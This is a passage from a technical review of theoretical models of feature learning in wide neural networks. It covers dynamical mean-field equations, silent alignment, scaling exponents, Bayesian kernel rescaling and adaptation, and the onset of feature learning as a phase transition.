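*Disordered Dynamics in High Dimensions* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2026) explains how to treat such a dependence in a simpler system, where N units influence one another through a symmetric random matrix. If one more unit is added, its input from the others is a sum of N small random terms. This input is Gaussian, and its covariance at times t and t′ is the average of hᵢ(t)hᵢ(t′) over the units. The new unit also disturbs each of the others by an amount of order 1/√N, and these disturbances return through the same couplings. The N returning contributions, each of order 1/N, add up to a term of order one, which acts as a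 memory of the unit's own past. A response function gives the strength of this memory by measuring how much a small push at one time changes a unit at a later time.

The same reasoning for a deep network gives two equations for a typical neuron in layer l:

h(x, t) = u(x, t) + γ₀ ∫₀ᵗ ds Σₚ [A(x, t; xₚ, s) + Δₚ(s) K⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾(x, t; xₚ, s)] g(xₚ, s)

z(x, t) = r(x, t) + γ₀ ∫₀ᵗ ds Σₚ [B(x, t; xₚ, s) + Δₚ(s) G⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾(x, t; xₚ, s)] σ(h(xₚ, s))

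Here z is the gradient signal that arrives from above, and g = σ′(h)z. The inputs u and r are independent Gaussian processes with covariances K⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ and G⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾, while A and B are response functions. All neurons in the layer are independent samples of this process, and its averages must reproduce the kernels:

K⁽ˡ⁾ = ⟨σ(h)σ(h)⟩ and G⁽ˡ⁾ = ⟨g g⟩.

This is a self-consistency condition, like the one for the magnetization m. As γ₀ goes to zero, the integrals vanish, h becomes Gaussian and the kernels stay constant during training. The derivation relies on heuristic methods from physics, but at γ₀ = 1 it gives the same process that Yang and Hu found by a different method in 2021.

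### Solving the equations

Bordelon and Pehlevan solve these equations by repeated sampling:

1. Guess the kernels and response functions of every layer.
2. Compute the tangent kernel and integrate the output equation to get the errors Δₚ(t) throughout training.
3. For each layer, draw many samples of u and r, using the current kernels as covariances.
4. Solve the equations for h and z for each sample, from the start of training to the end.
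5. Average over the samples to get new kernels and response functions.
6. Mix the new values with the old ones, at 60% to 40%, and return to step 2 until nothing changes.

A network with three hidden layers takes about 15 rounds. The main problem is the memory and computation each round needs. With P inputs and T time steps, a kernel has P²T² entries. For 100 inputs and 100 time steps, each kernel in each layer has 10⁸ entries, or 400 megabytes at four bytes each. The matrix multiplications take on the order of P³T³ = 10¹² operations, whereas training a network of width N = 1,000 on the same data takes about PN²T = 10¹⁰. With 60,000 images and the same number of steps, a single kernel would take up 144 terabytes.

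Solving the theory takes less computation than running the experiment only if N is much larger than PT, a problem Ringel and colleagues warned about. Two-layer networks require less computation because they need their kernels only at equal times, which reduces the number of entries from 10⁸ to 10⁶. Deep linear networks also require less because they need no sampling.

### Growth along the target direction

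One can solve the two-layer linear network, where σ(h) = h, almost entirely by hand. Suppose the training inputs are at right angles to one another, with xₚ·xₚ/d = 1, so that the feature kernel starts as the identity matrix. The outputs on the training set then always point along the label vector y. Let f be the length of the output vector, and let H be the feature kernel's value along y. The equations reduce to

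dH/dt = 2γ₀² f (|y| − f)

df/dt = 2H (|y| − f).

Dividing one by the other gives H dH = γ₀² f df, so H² − γ₀²f² never changes. It starts at one, and therefore

H = √(1 + γ₀²f²).

The kernel stays at one in every direction perpendicular to y. By the end of training it is

K = I + (√(1 + γ₀²|y|²) − 1) yyᵀ/|y|².

In the lazy limit, H stays at one and the error decays as e^(−2t). With strong feature learning, growth in the output enlarges the kernel, which makes the output grow faster. If γ₀|y| = 100 and |y| = 1, the network reaches 90% of its target about 30 times sooner than in the lazy limit. It spends 41% of that time reaching the first 10%, whereas in the lazy limit the share is under 5%.

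### Silent alignment

In the same example, when the output has reached a tenth of its target, the loss is still at 81% of its initial value. But H is already about 10, so the feature kernel is ten times larger along the labels than in any other direction.

The tangent kernel nearly has its final shape by then. On these inputs it equals 2H along y and 1 + H in all other directions, a ratio of 1.82, and further training raises that ratio only to 1.98. The kernel mostly just grows in size after this point, from about 20 to 200 along y. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan described this effect in 2022 for networks with small initial weights. They called it silent alignment because the kernel aligns with the target before the loss has fallen much. Silent alignment requires strong feature learning. With γ₀|y| = 1, the feature kernel has grown by only 0.5% along y when the output reaches a tenth of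 its target.

Silent alignment helps explain why regression with a trained network's tangent kernel often gives nearly the same predictions as the network. If the kernel grows but keeps its shape while the loss falls, the growth changes only the speed of learning, and the network learns the same function as regression with the final kernel.

With weight decay there is a more general argument. When training comes to rest, the decay term λθ balances the gradient of the loss. Take the inner product of both sides with ∂f(x)/∂θ. The gradient side becomes Σₚ Θ(x, xₚ)Δₚ. If multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c^κ, as in a ReLU network without offsets, the other side becomes λκ f(x). Hence

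f(x) = (1/(λκ)) Σₚ Θ(x, xₚ) Δₚ,

which is kernel ridge regression with the final tangent kernel and a ridge of λκ. Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks*, checked this with a two-layer network of width 5,000 trained on 300 CIFAR-10 images from two classes. With weight decay, the final kernel reproduced the network's predictions on test images. Without it, the kernel did not, so silent alignment is not a reliable substitute for weight decay. They also derive a separate adapted kernel for networks at equilibrium under noise.

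### Comparisons with trained networks

Bordelon and Pehlevan trained a tanh network with three hidden layers of 2,500 neurons on ten CIFAR-10 images. The theory reproduced the loss curves, both kernels in every layer and the distribution of pre-activations before and after training. The kernels of narrower networks also matched the theory almost perfectly once the width reached about 500. In a two-layer ReLU network, strong feature learning made the pre-activations asymmetric and heavy-tailed, as the theory predicted. These tests are demanding because they compare whole distributions as well as the loss, but training on ten images provides little evidence about learning from a realistic dataset.

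A linear network with five hidden layers of 1,000 neurons shows why one needs the full equations. At γ₀ = 1, the frozen kernel gave the wrong loss curve. Dropping the response functions A and B also gave the wrong curve and underestimated the change in the kernels. An expansion in powers of γ₀ failed too, but it works when feature learning is weak. In that regime, the tangent kernel changes by a fraction of order Lγ₀², where L is the number of hidden layers. Standard scaling corresponds to γ₀² = 1/N, so the kernel of a network with ten hidden layers of 1,000 neurons changes by roughly 1%.

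For larger datasets, Bordelon and Pehlevan tested a prediction of the theory instead of solving its equations. At fixed γ₀, sufficiently wide networks should learn in the same way whatever their width. Convolutional networks with 250 and 500 channels, trained to tell aeroplanes from boats in CIFAR, had nearly the same loss and kernel alignment throughout training. Larger γ₀ sped up training and improved alignment. In a deeper version of the network, however, the final test accuracy hardly depended on γ₀.

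### Fluctuations at finite width

In a network of finite width N, the kernels vary with the random initial weights. The probability of a set of kernels scales as exp(N·S), where the function S is stationary at the theory's infinite-width solution. Expanding S around that solution gives Gaussian fluctuations of order 1/√N. The average kernels also shift by order 1/N.

Fluctuations in the feature kernel are largest in the later layers because random errors accumulate during the forward pass, while the gradient kernel fluctuates most in the early layers because its errors accumulate during the backward pass.

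These estimates assume that P and T stay fixed as N grows. According to *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon, 2026), the infinite-width theory overestimates performance when the total data are large compared with the model, as is usual for large language models.

### Learning rates that transfer across widths

Width consistency lets engineers find a good learning rate on a small network and reuse it for a large one. Under standard scaling, the best learning rate changes as the network gets wider. Yang, Hu and colleagues made the reuse possible with μP, a choice of scaling and learning rates that has the same effect on features as mean-field scaling.

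The tangent kernel may explain why networks of different widths can share a learning rate. Let Λ be its largest eigenvalue on the training set. A gradient step of size η multiplies the error along the corresponding eigenvector by 1 − ηΛ, so the error grows from step to step if ηΛ exceeds 2. Since Λ grows as the kernel aligns with the target, a learning rate that is stable at the start can become unstable later. If Λ changes in the same way during training at every width, the largest stable learning rate is also the same.

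Lauditi and colleagues confirmed this in deep linear networks. Under μP, Λ grew consistently across widths and the best learning rate transferred. Under standard scaling, the leading singular values of the weights depended strongly on width. In convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, these singular values behaved similarly at widths of 256 and 2,048. On ImageNet and in language modelling, however, training changed the whole spectrum, not just the leading values. Lauditi and colleagues say there is still no complete explanation for networks whose loss depends strongly on width but whose best learning rate does not.

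### Large datasets, residual networks and transformers

If P and d grow with the width, averaging over random data gives equations without a separate entry for every pair of examples. In their review, Bordelon and Pehlevan do this for deep linear residual networks, where each layer adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. All hidden signals stay Gaussian, so correlation and response functions determine both the training and the test loss. If each correction is scaled by 1/√L, the random contributions of L layers have a fixed total variance, and the equations have a limit at infinite depth. In this model, increasing the width relative to the input dimension lowers the test loss.

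Montanari and Urbani studied nonlinear two-layer networks. They let P and d grow together, then took the limit of large width. Their teacher has at most a few neurons, as Zhou and colleagues note. Montanari and Urbani found that the network first learns the teacher's features and only much later fits the noise in the labels. A training run that stops in between can therefore have a lower test error than one that continues until it fits every label, and a theory of the final state alone would not describe this benefit.

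Bordelon, Noci and colleagues extended the theory to nonlinear residual networks in 2023. Transformers, the architecture behind language models, can grow in several ways. They contain attention heads, which are parallel units that combine information from different positions in the text. Bordelon, Chaudhry and Pehlevan showed in 2024 that the limiting theory depends on whether one increases the number of heads or the size of each head.

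### Scaling exponents on hard and easy tasks

Feature learning can speed up training by a constant factor, or it can change the exponent of the power law by which the error falls with training time. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan showed in 2024 that the effect depends on how hard the task is for the initial kernel.

Suppose the kernel's eigenvalues λᵢ fall as i^(−b) and the target's power in mode i falls as i^(−1−bβ). With a fixed kernel, mode i takes about 1/λᵢ = iᵇ time to learn. A small β means that much of the target's power lies in modes that the network learns slowly. By time t, the network has learned about t^(1/b) modes, and the error from the rest falls as t^(−β).

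A rough version of their result follows from the linear network above. There the gradient kernel grows with the size of the learned weights, and it speeds up learning in every direction. The squared size of these weights is the sum of vᵢ²/λᵢ over the learned modes. If β is above one, this sum converges, so the speed-up settles at a constant and the exponent remains β. If β is below one, the sum grows as n^(b(1−β)) with the number n of learned modes, and the speed of learning grows as its square root. The network then learns mode n at a time of order n^(b(1+β)/2), and the error falls as

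E ∼ t^(−2β/(1+β)).

| β | Exponent with a fixed kernel | Exponent with feature learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

For β = 0.5, ten times as much training divides the error by 3.2 with the fixed kernel and by 4.6 with feature learning. Feature learning nearly doubles the exponent for the hardest tasks. Experiments with nonlinear networks, on functions defined on a circle and on images, supported the distinction between hard and easy tasks. The exponents describe how error falls with training time when neither width nor data limits performance, so they are not the same as the exponents of learning curves in P. Later work on two-layer networks with quadratic activation, which Lauditi and colleagues summarise, relates scaling laws to the spectrum of the trained weights.

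### What averaging over neurons discards

Any rotation that mixes the neurons' activations leaves the feature kernel unchanged. For example, a layer might have two neurons and receive two inputs. If one neuron has an activation of 1 on the first input and 0 on the second, and the other neuron does the reverse, the kernel is 1/2 for each input with itself and zero between the two. The kernel is the same if one neuron has an activation of 0.71 on both inputs and the other has 0.71 on the first and −0.71 on the second, although neither neuron is then selective for one input.

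In addition to the kernel, the full theory includes a one-neuron process that gives the distribution of activations across the layer. Two networks can have the same kernels but different distributions. However, because the theory treats neurons as independent samples, it doesn't specify which neuron in one layer feeds which neuron in the next. A feature that only one neuron in 1,000 computes contributes about a thousandth of the average. If still only one neuron computes it as the network gets wider, the feature drops out of the theory.

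## Bayesian networks: a kernel rescaled or reshaped by data

A theory of the Gibbs posterior describes only the final distribution of the weights, so it does not need kernels at pairs of times. Integrating most of the weights out of their joint probability leaves a probability of the form exp(−S) for a few collective variables, where S is what physicists call the effective action. When S grows in proportion to N, almost all the probability lies close to the minimum of S, the saddle point. Setting the derivatives of S to zero gives self-consistency equations.

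The choice of collective variables depends on which weights one integrates out first. In a two-layer network, integrating out the readout weights leaves the hidden kernel K on the training inputs, and S is minus the exponent in the earlier formula for p(K | y). With 1,000 examples, K has about 500,000 distinct entries. If the network is linear, one can integrate out the hidden weights instead. For fixed readout weights, the output f(x) = (1/√N) Σᵢ aᵢhᵢ(x) is a sum of independent Gaussian terms, so it is Gaussian with covariance qC(x, x′), where C(x, x′) = x·x′/d and

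q = (1/N) Σᵢ aᵢ².

A single number then does the work of the whole table.

Theories of kernel rescaling predict the network's output from the infinite-width kernel multiplied by a constant factor like q. In theories of kernel adaptation, which track the whole kernel, training changes the kernel's shape. In *From Kernels to Features*, Rubin, Fischer and colleagues (2025) derive both kinds of theory from the same posterior and ask how such different descriptions can both match trained networks.

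### One factor for each layer

Before training, q is the average of the squares of N standard Gaussian variables, so it has mean one and its probability falls off as exp{−(N/2)(q − ln q − 1)}. In 2021 Qianyi Li and Haim Sompolinsky extended the calculation to deep linear networks by integrating out the weights layer by layer, starting from the output. Each hidden layer contributes one factor qₗ. Baglioni, Keup and colleagues (2026) recount in *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* that later work showed this reduction is exact for any N and P.

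Let K₀ be the infinite-width kernel of the whole network and Q = q₁q₂…q_L the product of the factors. For L hidden layers of width N, the action is

S = (N/2) Σₗ (qₗ − ln qₗ) + ½ ln det(QK₀ + T·I) + ½ yᵀ(QK₀ + T·I)⁻¹y.

The first term keeps every factor close to one. The other two measure how poorly a Gaussian process with kernel QK₀ accounts for the labels. As N goes to infinity at fixed P, every factor tends to one, but in the proportional limit the labels can move them away from one.

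Setting the derivatives to zero gives the same value q in every layer:

q = 1 − (1/N) { tr[QK₀M] − yᵀM QK₀ M y }, with M = (QK₀ + T·I)⁻¹ and Q = qᴸ.

At low temperature this simplifies to

q = 1 − (P/N)(1 − s/qᴸ), with s = yᵀK₀⁻¹y/P.

The number s compares the labels with the outputs of an untrained, random network. It is about one for labels that such a network could typically have produced, and larger for labels that vary more sharply between similar inputs. The table gives the total factor Q for s = 4.

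| P/N | Q with one hidden layer | Q with ten hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.23 | 2.20 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 3.53 |
| 2.5 | 2.50 | 3.78 |

Ten hidden layers more than double the kernel, even when each layer has ten times as many neurons as there are examples. A width that brings a shallow network close to its infinite-width limit may therefore be far too small for a deep one.

### Regression with the rescaled kernel

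The average prediction is ordinary kernel ridge regression with QK₀ in place of K₀:

f(x) = Σₚ QK₀(x, xₚ) αₚ, with α = (QK₀ + T·I)⁻¹y.

Dividing through by Q shows that the rescaled kernel QK₀ with ridge T gives the same average prediction as K₀ with ridge T/Q. The rescaling therefore affects the average prediction only by changing the ridge, and it has no effect at zero temperature, where the ridge is zero.

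The factor still matters for a single sampled network, whose expected squared error at x is (y(x) − f(x))² plus the variance of its output. With k₀ for the list of values K₀(x, xₚ), the variance is

v(x) = QK₀(x, x) − Q² k₀ᵀ(QK₀ + T·I)⁻¹k₀.

At zero temperature, v is proportional to Q. A finite network can then have a lower average error than an infinitely wide one only because its predictions vary less between samples.

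Rescaling cannot remove the need for many examples to learn sparse parity. QK₀ has the same eigenfunctions as K₀, and multiplying all the eigenvalues by one number doesn't increase the useful ones relative to the rest. At zero temperature, the average prediction therefore needs as many examples as with K₀. The factors have closure, and where the theory holds, they determine test error once K₀ and the labels are known. They have almost no structure, since the features the network has learned cannot be identified from L numbers.

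### The Equivalent Wishart Ansatz

In a nonlinear network, one cannot integrate out the hidden weights exactly. Li and Sompolinsky proposed using the ReLU kernel in their linear formula, which worked surprisingly well for about 100 examples and fewer than five layers. In 2023, Pacelli and colleagues derived the single factor q for networks with one hidden layer and a general activation function, relying on an informal argument that certain sums over many examples are Gaussian. Neither result explained why deeper nonlinear networks should follow the same rule.

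Baglioni and colleagues address this with an assumption about random kernels. A hidden kernel is an average over N neurons of the products σ(hᵢ(x))σ(hᵢ(x′)). If σ is linear, this average has a known distribution, named after the statistician John Wishart. For any fixed list v of P numbers, the quantity vᵀKv then equals its mean times a random factor q, whose distribution is the one given above whatever v is. The Equivalent Wishart Ansatz assumes that the same property holds in each layer of a nonlinear network. Using it from the last hidden layer down to the first gives

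vᵀK⁽ᴸ⁾v = q_L … q₂q₁ · vᵀK₀v,

and the action for deep linear networks follows with the nonlinear K₀.

Baglioni and colleagues checked the assumption on untrained networks by drawing 5,000 samples of the product Q for a fixed v. As N and P grew together, up to 500 examples, their distribution approached the predicted one. This held for erf and ReLU networks and for CIFAR-10, MNIST and Gaussian inputs. However, the posterior favours particular lists v that depend on the labels, and no one can check them all. The more important test is whether the theory predicts the errors of trained networks.

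For that test they sampled the posterior of networks with 200 neurons per layer and up to about ten hidden layers, using up to 500 training examples. The tasks were to tell 0s from 1s in MNIST, tell cars from planes in CIFAR-10, and learn a linear rule on Gaussian inputs. Each measurement used around ten million samples. The infinite-width prediction got worse as depth and P/N increased, while the rescaled kernel's predictions closely matched both the training and test error.

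For ReLU networks on Gaussian data, the infinite-width and rescaled curves cross at about three hidden layers, and the sampled networks follow the rescaled curve on both sides of the crossing. A first-order correction to the infinite-width theory cannot produce a crossing, because it is proportional to LP/N with a fixed sign.

The approximation is worst when both L and P/N are large. At P/N = 2.5, the predicted test error of the deeper erf networks on Gaussian data was off by up to 5–8%, and for ReLU networks the theory began to fail beyond three hidden layers. At the same ratio, the theory remained accurate in most cases on MNIST and CIFAR-10, although ReLU networks with six or more hidden layers could jump to a better solution that the theory doesn't predict.

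For convolutional networks, the ansatz itself predicts that the kernel changes shape. These networks process an image in patches, and the infinite-width kernel compares each patch only with the patch at the same position in another image. At finite width, a table qᵢⱼ with one entry for each pair of positions replaces the single factor, so the data can also give weight to comparisons between different positions. Baglioni and colleagues tested this on MNIST with one convolutional layer, 500 examples, and images divided into two or four patches. The predictions closely matched the sampled networks as the number of channels varied. The researchers did not compare the theory with deep convolutional networks.

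### A rank-one change along the labels

A linear network shows how a hidden layer can change shape while a single factor still predicts its output. In a two-layer network, the output is √q times one normalised combination of the neurons, u(x) = Σᵢ aᵢhᵢ(x)/|a|. At low temperature the labels fix this combination at y/√q on the training inputs. The other N − 1 independent combinations have no effect on the output, so they keep their prior distribution. Averaging the products of pre-activations over neurons gives the mean hidden kernel

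K = (1 − 1/N) C + yyᵀ/(Nq).

The data add to the kernel a rank-one term built from the label vector y alone. Its entries are positive for two inputs with the same label and negative for two with opposite labels, so the hidden layer represents inputs of the same class as more alike.

Suppose the inputs are orthogonal, with C = I, and the labels are ±1. Then s = q = 1. With P = N, the hidden kernel doubles along the label direction and stays at one in every perpendicular direction, but the predictor is the same as at infinite width.

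Under mean-field scaling the output is smaller by a factor of √N, so the combination u must be √N times larger to fit the same labels. The rank-one term becomes yyᵀ/q. If N is much larger than P, q satisfies q² − q = |y|², which gives q = 10.5 for 100 examples. The hidden kernel grows by this factor along the labels and stays at one in other directions. Gradient flow without noise gave almost the same growth on these inputs, a factor of √101, or about 10.

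The rescaled kernel, by contrast, is 10.5 times larger in every direction. The two kernels still give the same average prediction, because regression multiplies the kernel by a single vector of coefficients, α, which here points along y, where the kernels agree. We therefore cannot tell them apart with a single regression task.

### Separation of scales

In a nonlinear network, a change in the pre-activations alters the activation kernel in a more complicated way. *Separation of Scales and a Thermodynamic Description of Feature Learning* (Seroussi, Naveh and Ringel, 2021) describes each layer l by two slow variables, the covariance C⁽ˡ⁾ of the pre-activations and the activation kernel K⁽ˡ⁾. They are slow in the sense that they are averages over neurons and fluctuate much less than individual neurons do.

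At infinite width, C⁽ˡ⁾ equals K⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾, the activation kernel of the layer below. At finite width the layers above also affect it. For hidden layers of equal width below the last,

[C⁽ˡ⁾]⁻¹ = [K⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾]⁻¹ + 2 ∂D(C⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ ‖ K⁽ˡ⁾)/∂C⁽ˡ⁾.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two Gaussian distributions with these covariances, a measure of how different they are. If the next layer has moved away from what layer l would produce at random, the extra term shifts layer l to reduce the mismatch. When σ is the error function, K⁽ˡ⁾ follows from C⁽ˡ⁾ by an arcsine formula like the one for the frozen kernel, so the equations form a closed system.

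The labels enter at the last hidden layer. If that layer is linear, its kernel K obeys

K⁻¹ = [K⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾]⁻¹ − (1/N)(δδᵀ − (K + T·I)⁻¹), with δ = (y − f)/T.

Subtracting δδᵀ from the inverse kernel enlarges the kernel along the remaining training error, so the network responds more strongly in the directions where it still fits the labels badly. To leading order, a similar term appears for a nonlinear layer.

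Seroussi and colleagues measure the strength of this effect by

χ = (1/N) δᵀK⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾δ.

Feature learning is strong when χ is about one or larger. For example, suppose a network has width N = 1,000 and 1,000 training examples, with labels of +1 or −1 that lie along a kernel direction with eigenvalue 100. If δ is estimated from the infinite-width prediction, χ is about 0.01 in standard scaling and about 10 in mean-field scaling. An expansion in powers of 1/N treats χ as small, so it fails in the mean-field case, even though 1/N is 0.001 in both.

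The theory includes all orders in χ and treats only 1/N as small. Correlations between neurons are then negligible, and if the kernel has many large eigenvalues, the pre-activations stay nearly Gaussian even though their covariance changes considerably. Having many large eigenvalues usually requires both a large dataset and a large input dimension. Without them, the distribution can be far from Gaussian, as in a network with two inputs whose neurons form a clover-leaf pattern.

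Seroussi and colleagues tested the equations on erf networks with two hidden layers, using 512 or 1,024 Gaussian inputs labeled by a teacher network with one neuron in each hidden layer. They scaled down the output weights, as in mean-field scaling, because they otherwise saw hardly any feature learning in wide fully connected networks. As the networks and datasets grew, the most variable combination of first-layer weights approached a Gaussian distribution, as the theory requires.

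### Forward and backward equations

In *Critical feature learning in deep neural networks*, Fischer, Lindner and colleagues (2024) do not assume that trained pre-activations are Gaussian. They write the prior over outputs as a mixture of Gaussian processes with different kernels, where the variance of the kernels is of order 1/N. Training gives more weight to the kernels that make the labels probable. To find the most probable kernel in every layer, they introduce a second table B⁽ˡ⁾ for each layer, which carries information about the labels backwards through the network.

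At the last hidden layer this table is

B⁽ᴸ⁾ = ½ M (yyᵀ − K⁽ᴸ⁾ − T·I) M, with M = (K⁽ᴸ⁾ + T·I)⁻¹.

It measures the difference between the kernel and the target kernel yyᵀ. Multiplying out the brackets gives half of δδᵀ − M, so the labels enter exactly as they do in the equations of Seroussi and colleagues. For two different inputs p and r, the backward step is, to leading order,

B⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ₚᵣ = B⁽ˡ⁾ₚᵣ ⟨σ′(hₚ) σ′(hᵣ)⟩,

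where the average runs over neurons in layer l. The forward step computes K⁽ˡ⁾ = ⟨σ(h)σ(h)ᵀ⟩ over pre-activations with Gaussian covariance K⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾, each weighted by exp[σ(h)ᵀB⁽ˡ⁾σ(h)/N]. If two inputs have the same label and the kernel makes them too dissimilar, their entry in B tends to be positive. Neurons that respond alike to both inputs then get more weight. One repeats the two steps until the tables stop changing.

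The signal in B decays exponentially from the output towards the input, so early layers adapt less. A network also adapts more if its kernels vary more before training. The kernels vary most near a critical point, where a small change in the variance of the initial weights would switch the network between two qualitatively different regimes. Fischer and colleagues therefore expect the strongest adaptation there.

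They describe their equations as exact in the proportional limit, but a saddle point over a whole kernel is delicate there because about P²/2 entries fluctuate at once. In the linear example with orthogonal inputs and P = N, their saddle-point condition gives a kernel of 1.62 along the labels at low temperature, whereas the direct calculation gives 2. With ten times as many neurons as examples, the values are 1.09 and 1.10. Under mean-field scaling with N much larger than P, both methods give q.

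### Corrections to the saddle point

Rubin and colleagues explain how the need for corrections depends on the output scale. Their multi-scale adaptive theory describes the network by its P average training errors, ⟨y − f⟩, and calculates how fluctuations around them change the result. In a linear network, the saddle point alone gives

1/q = 1 − δᵀCδ/N

for standard scaling. The full equation for q, from the rescaling theory, has an additional term on the right, (1/N) tr[C(qC + T·I)⁻¹]. When P is proportional to N, this term can be as large as the one from the labels. The leading fluctuation correction of Rubin and colleagues supplies it to first order. In mean-field scaling the term from the labels has no factor 1/N, the fluctuations of the output shrink with the width, and the saddle point is enough.

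Rubin and colleagues tested this on a linearly separable task with 80 examples and 200 inputs, using a linear network with 100 hidden neurons. In mean-field scaling, the infinite-width kernel of standard theory failed to predict the network's outputs, but the saddle point matched them on both training and test examples. An erf network gave similar results. In standard scaling, feature learning was weak and all the theories were fairly accurate. The saddle point alone predicted slightly too small a test error, while the corrected theory agreed with the networks and with Li and Sompolinsky's formula. When the fluctuations were made larger than in standard scaling, the first correction was also insufficient.

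The rescaling and adaptive theories also agree on the average output of linear networks, but not on the output covariance. In mean-field scaling, how outputs vary across posterior samples depends on the task, and only the adaptive theory predicts this. One reason is that q differs by about 1/√N from sample to sample. A change in q changes the effective ridge, which shifts the predictions for many inputs together. This contributes a covariance of order 1/N, the same order as the rest of the output covariance under this scaling. A theory that fixes q at its saddle point omits this contribution.

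For nonlinear networks, whether a rescaled kernel still gives the average output depends on how one approximates the activation function. It does if one keeps only the covariance of the activations. With a finer approximation, the adaptive theory can predict that the number of examples needed to learn some targets grows as a lower power of d than with a fixed kernel, a change that no rescaling can produce.

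### How much adaptation matters for test error

*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026), a review, treats the choice between rescaling and adaptation as a question of what changes about the kernel during training. Experiments by Baglioni and colleagues suggest that the answer can differ between the hidden layer and the predictor. They trained ReLU networks with four hidden layers on 1,000 images of cars and planes, under both standard and mean-field scaling. In mean-field networks of width 4,000, the last hidden kernel developed clear blocks for the two classes. The rescaled kernel, which has no such blocks, still predicted the test error well under both scalings.

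Mean-field networks had a much lower error than standard networks. Their average predictions were about as accurate, and almost all of the improvement came from a smaller variance. According to the theory, predictions vary less between samples because the final kernel is smaller. Mean-field scaling makes the prior kernel 4,000 times smaller at this width, and training enlarges it by a factor of only about 240.

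Baglioni and colleagues conclude that the rescaled kernel should be the baseline for claims about adaptation. Most earlier comparisons used the infinite-width kernel, and a theory can improve on that kernel without getting the kernel's shape right. They also point out that adaptive theories require solving coupled equations for P × P tables, which in the proportional limit is not fundamentally easier than sampling the N × N weight matrices. Earlier tests of adaptive theories covered networks with two to four hidden layers, compared with ten in their own tests.

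This is a good argument about test error on the tasks they used, but those tasks don't show much about learning features that are hard to learn with a fixed kernel. The initial kernel can easily tell 0s from 1s or learn a linear rule. Theory gives a reason to expect rescaling to fail on harder targets. Vaintrob and Hänni's theorem implies that a mean-field Bayesian network can learn the product of all d inputs from a polynomial number of examples. A rescaled fully connected kernel is still rotation-invariant, so at zero temperature its average prediction on this target is no better than the fixed kernel's. The Bayesian network's ability to learn this target must therefore involve a change in the kernel's shape.

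In a more practical test, Lauditi and colleagues found that regression with their adaptive kernels had a lower test loss than regression with lazy kernels on benchmark datasets. Rescaling a kernel is equivalent to changing its ridge, so such a comparison shows the value of the new shape only if the lazy kernel also uses its best ridge.

The rescaled kernel is the better choice for predicting the test error of fully connected networks in standard scaling when P is no larger than about N, because it is accurate and takes little computation. In mean-field scaling, it can still predict the average error on easy tasks, but an adaptive theory is needed to explain the hidden layer, the output covariance or a faster decline in error on a hard target.

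Baglioni and colleagues suspect that fully connected networks may need more data than the proportional limit allows before changes in the kernel's shape have much effect on their predictions. They point to teacher–student networks, where specialisation takes a number of examples proportional to the square of the width. For a width of 1,000, that is on the order of a million examples, while their experiments used 1,000 or fewer.

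## Abrupt onset of feature learning as a phase transition

In many Bayesian networks, the hidden kernel changes gradually as the number of examples P grows or the temperature T falls. But for some targets, the hidden layer hardly changes until P or T crosses a threshold, and then some neurons align strongly with the target. Specialisation in teacher–student networks is one example. Physicists treat such a change as a phase transition, and self-consistency equations can predict the threshold.

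### Continuous and first-order transitions

It is convenient to absorb the factor 1/√d into the hidden weights, so that h = w·x and each weight has a prior variance of order 1/d. Let Φ be a neuron's alignment with a useful direction in input space, such as a teacher's weight vector. For large d its probability often has the form

p(Φ) ∝ exp[−d·s(Φ)],

where s is a cost minus a gain. The cost comes from the prior, which favours small weights. The gain comes from the labels, which favour neurons that reduce the remaining error.

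The shape of the gain decides how alignment begins. Let g be the strength of the data's influence, which grows with P and with 1/T, and compare two simple cases:

s(Φ) = ½(1 − g)Φ² + ¼Φ⁴

s(Φ) = ½Φ² − ¼gΦ⁴ + ⅙Φ⁶

In the first case, the most probable alignment is zero up to g = 1 and ±√(g − 1) above that. At g = 1.01 its magnitude is only 0.1. The transition is continuous, like the magnet's.

In the second case, the lowest-order term in the gain is fourth order in the alignment Φ, so a weakly aligned neuron gains almost nothing. Setting the derivative to zero gives Φ = gΦ³ − Φ⁵. Φ = 0 is always a solution, and nonzero minima appear once g exceeds 2. These are less probable than Φ = 0 until g reaches 4/√3 ≈ 2.31, where they become equally probable and lie at Φ ≈ ±1.32. The most probable alignment therefore jumps from zero to a nonzero value, which makes the transition first-order. At this g,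 with d = 150, an alignment at the top of the barrier between the minima is about 200 million times less probable than one at a minimum, so noisy training seldom crosses the barrier.

The neurons in a network cannot all jump together, because g depends on the error they jointly leave. If every neuron aligned, the error would shrink and the gain from aligning would no longer outweigh the penalty. Instead, just enough neurons align to keep the two minima about equally deep. Similarly, when water vapour is compressed, droplets form and relieve the pressure, and the liquid and vapour coexist until no vapour is left. The aligned neurons correspond to the droplets, although they have no positions in space.

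### A cubic target

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, found this coexistence in a small teacher–student problem. Grokking is a sudden rise in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training examples. Their target depends on a single direction w* of length one:

y = z + ε(z³ − 3z), with z = w*·x and ε = −0.3.

The student has one hidden layer of erf neurons and uses mean-field scaling. Before the transition, its remaining error has the form bz + c(z³ − 3z), where b and c are the unlearned linear and cubic parts. Let v be the prior variance of the readout weights. If the hidden weights have prior variance 0.5/d, the overlap Φ = w·w* has

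s(Φ) = Φ² − (u/π) r (b − cr)², with r = Φ²/(1 + Φ²) and u = vP²/(N²dT²).

For a small overlap, r is close to Φ² and only the linear error b matters. The gain is then quadratic, which widens the Gaussian distribution of overlaps without moving its peak. A larger overlap pushes the erf function into its flat range, where its response has a negative cubic part like the teacher's. Since c is negative, −cr adds to b, so the gain grows faster than Φ² and produces two new minima near Φ = ±1.

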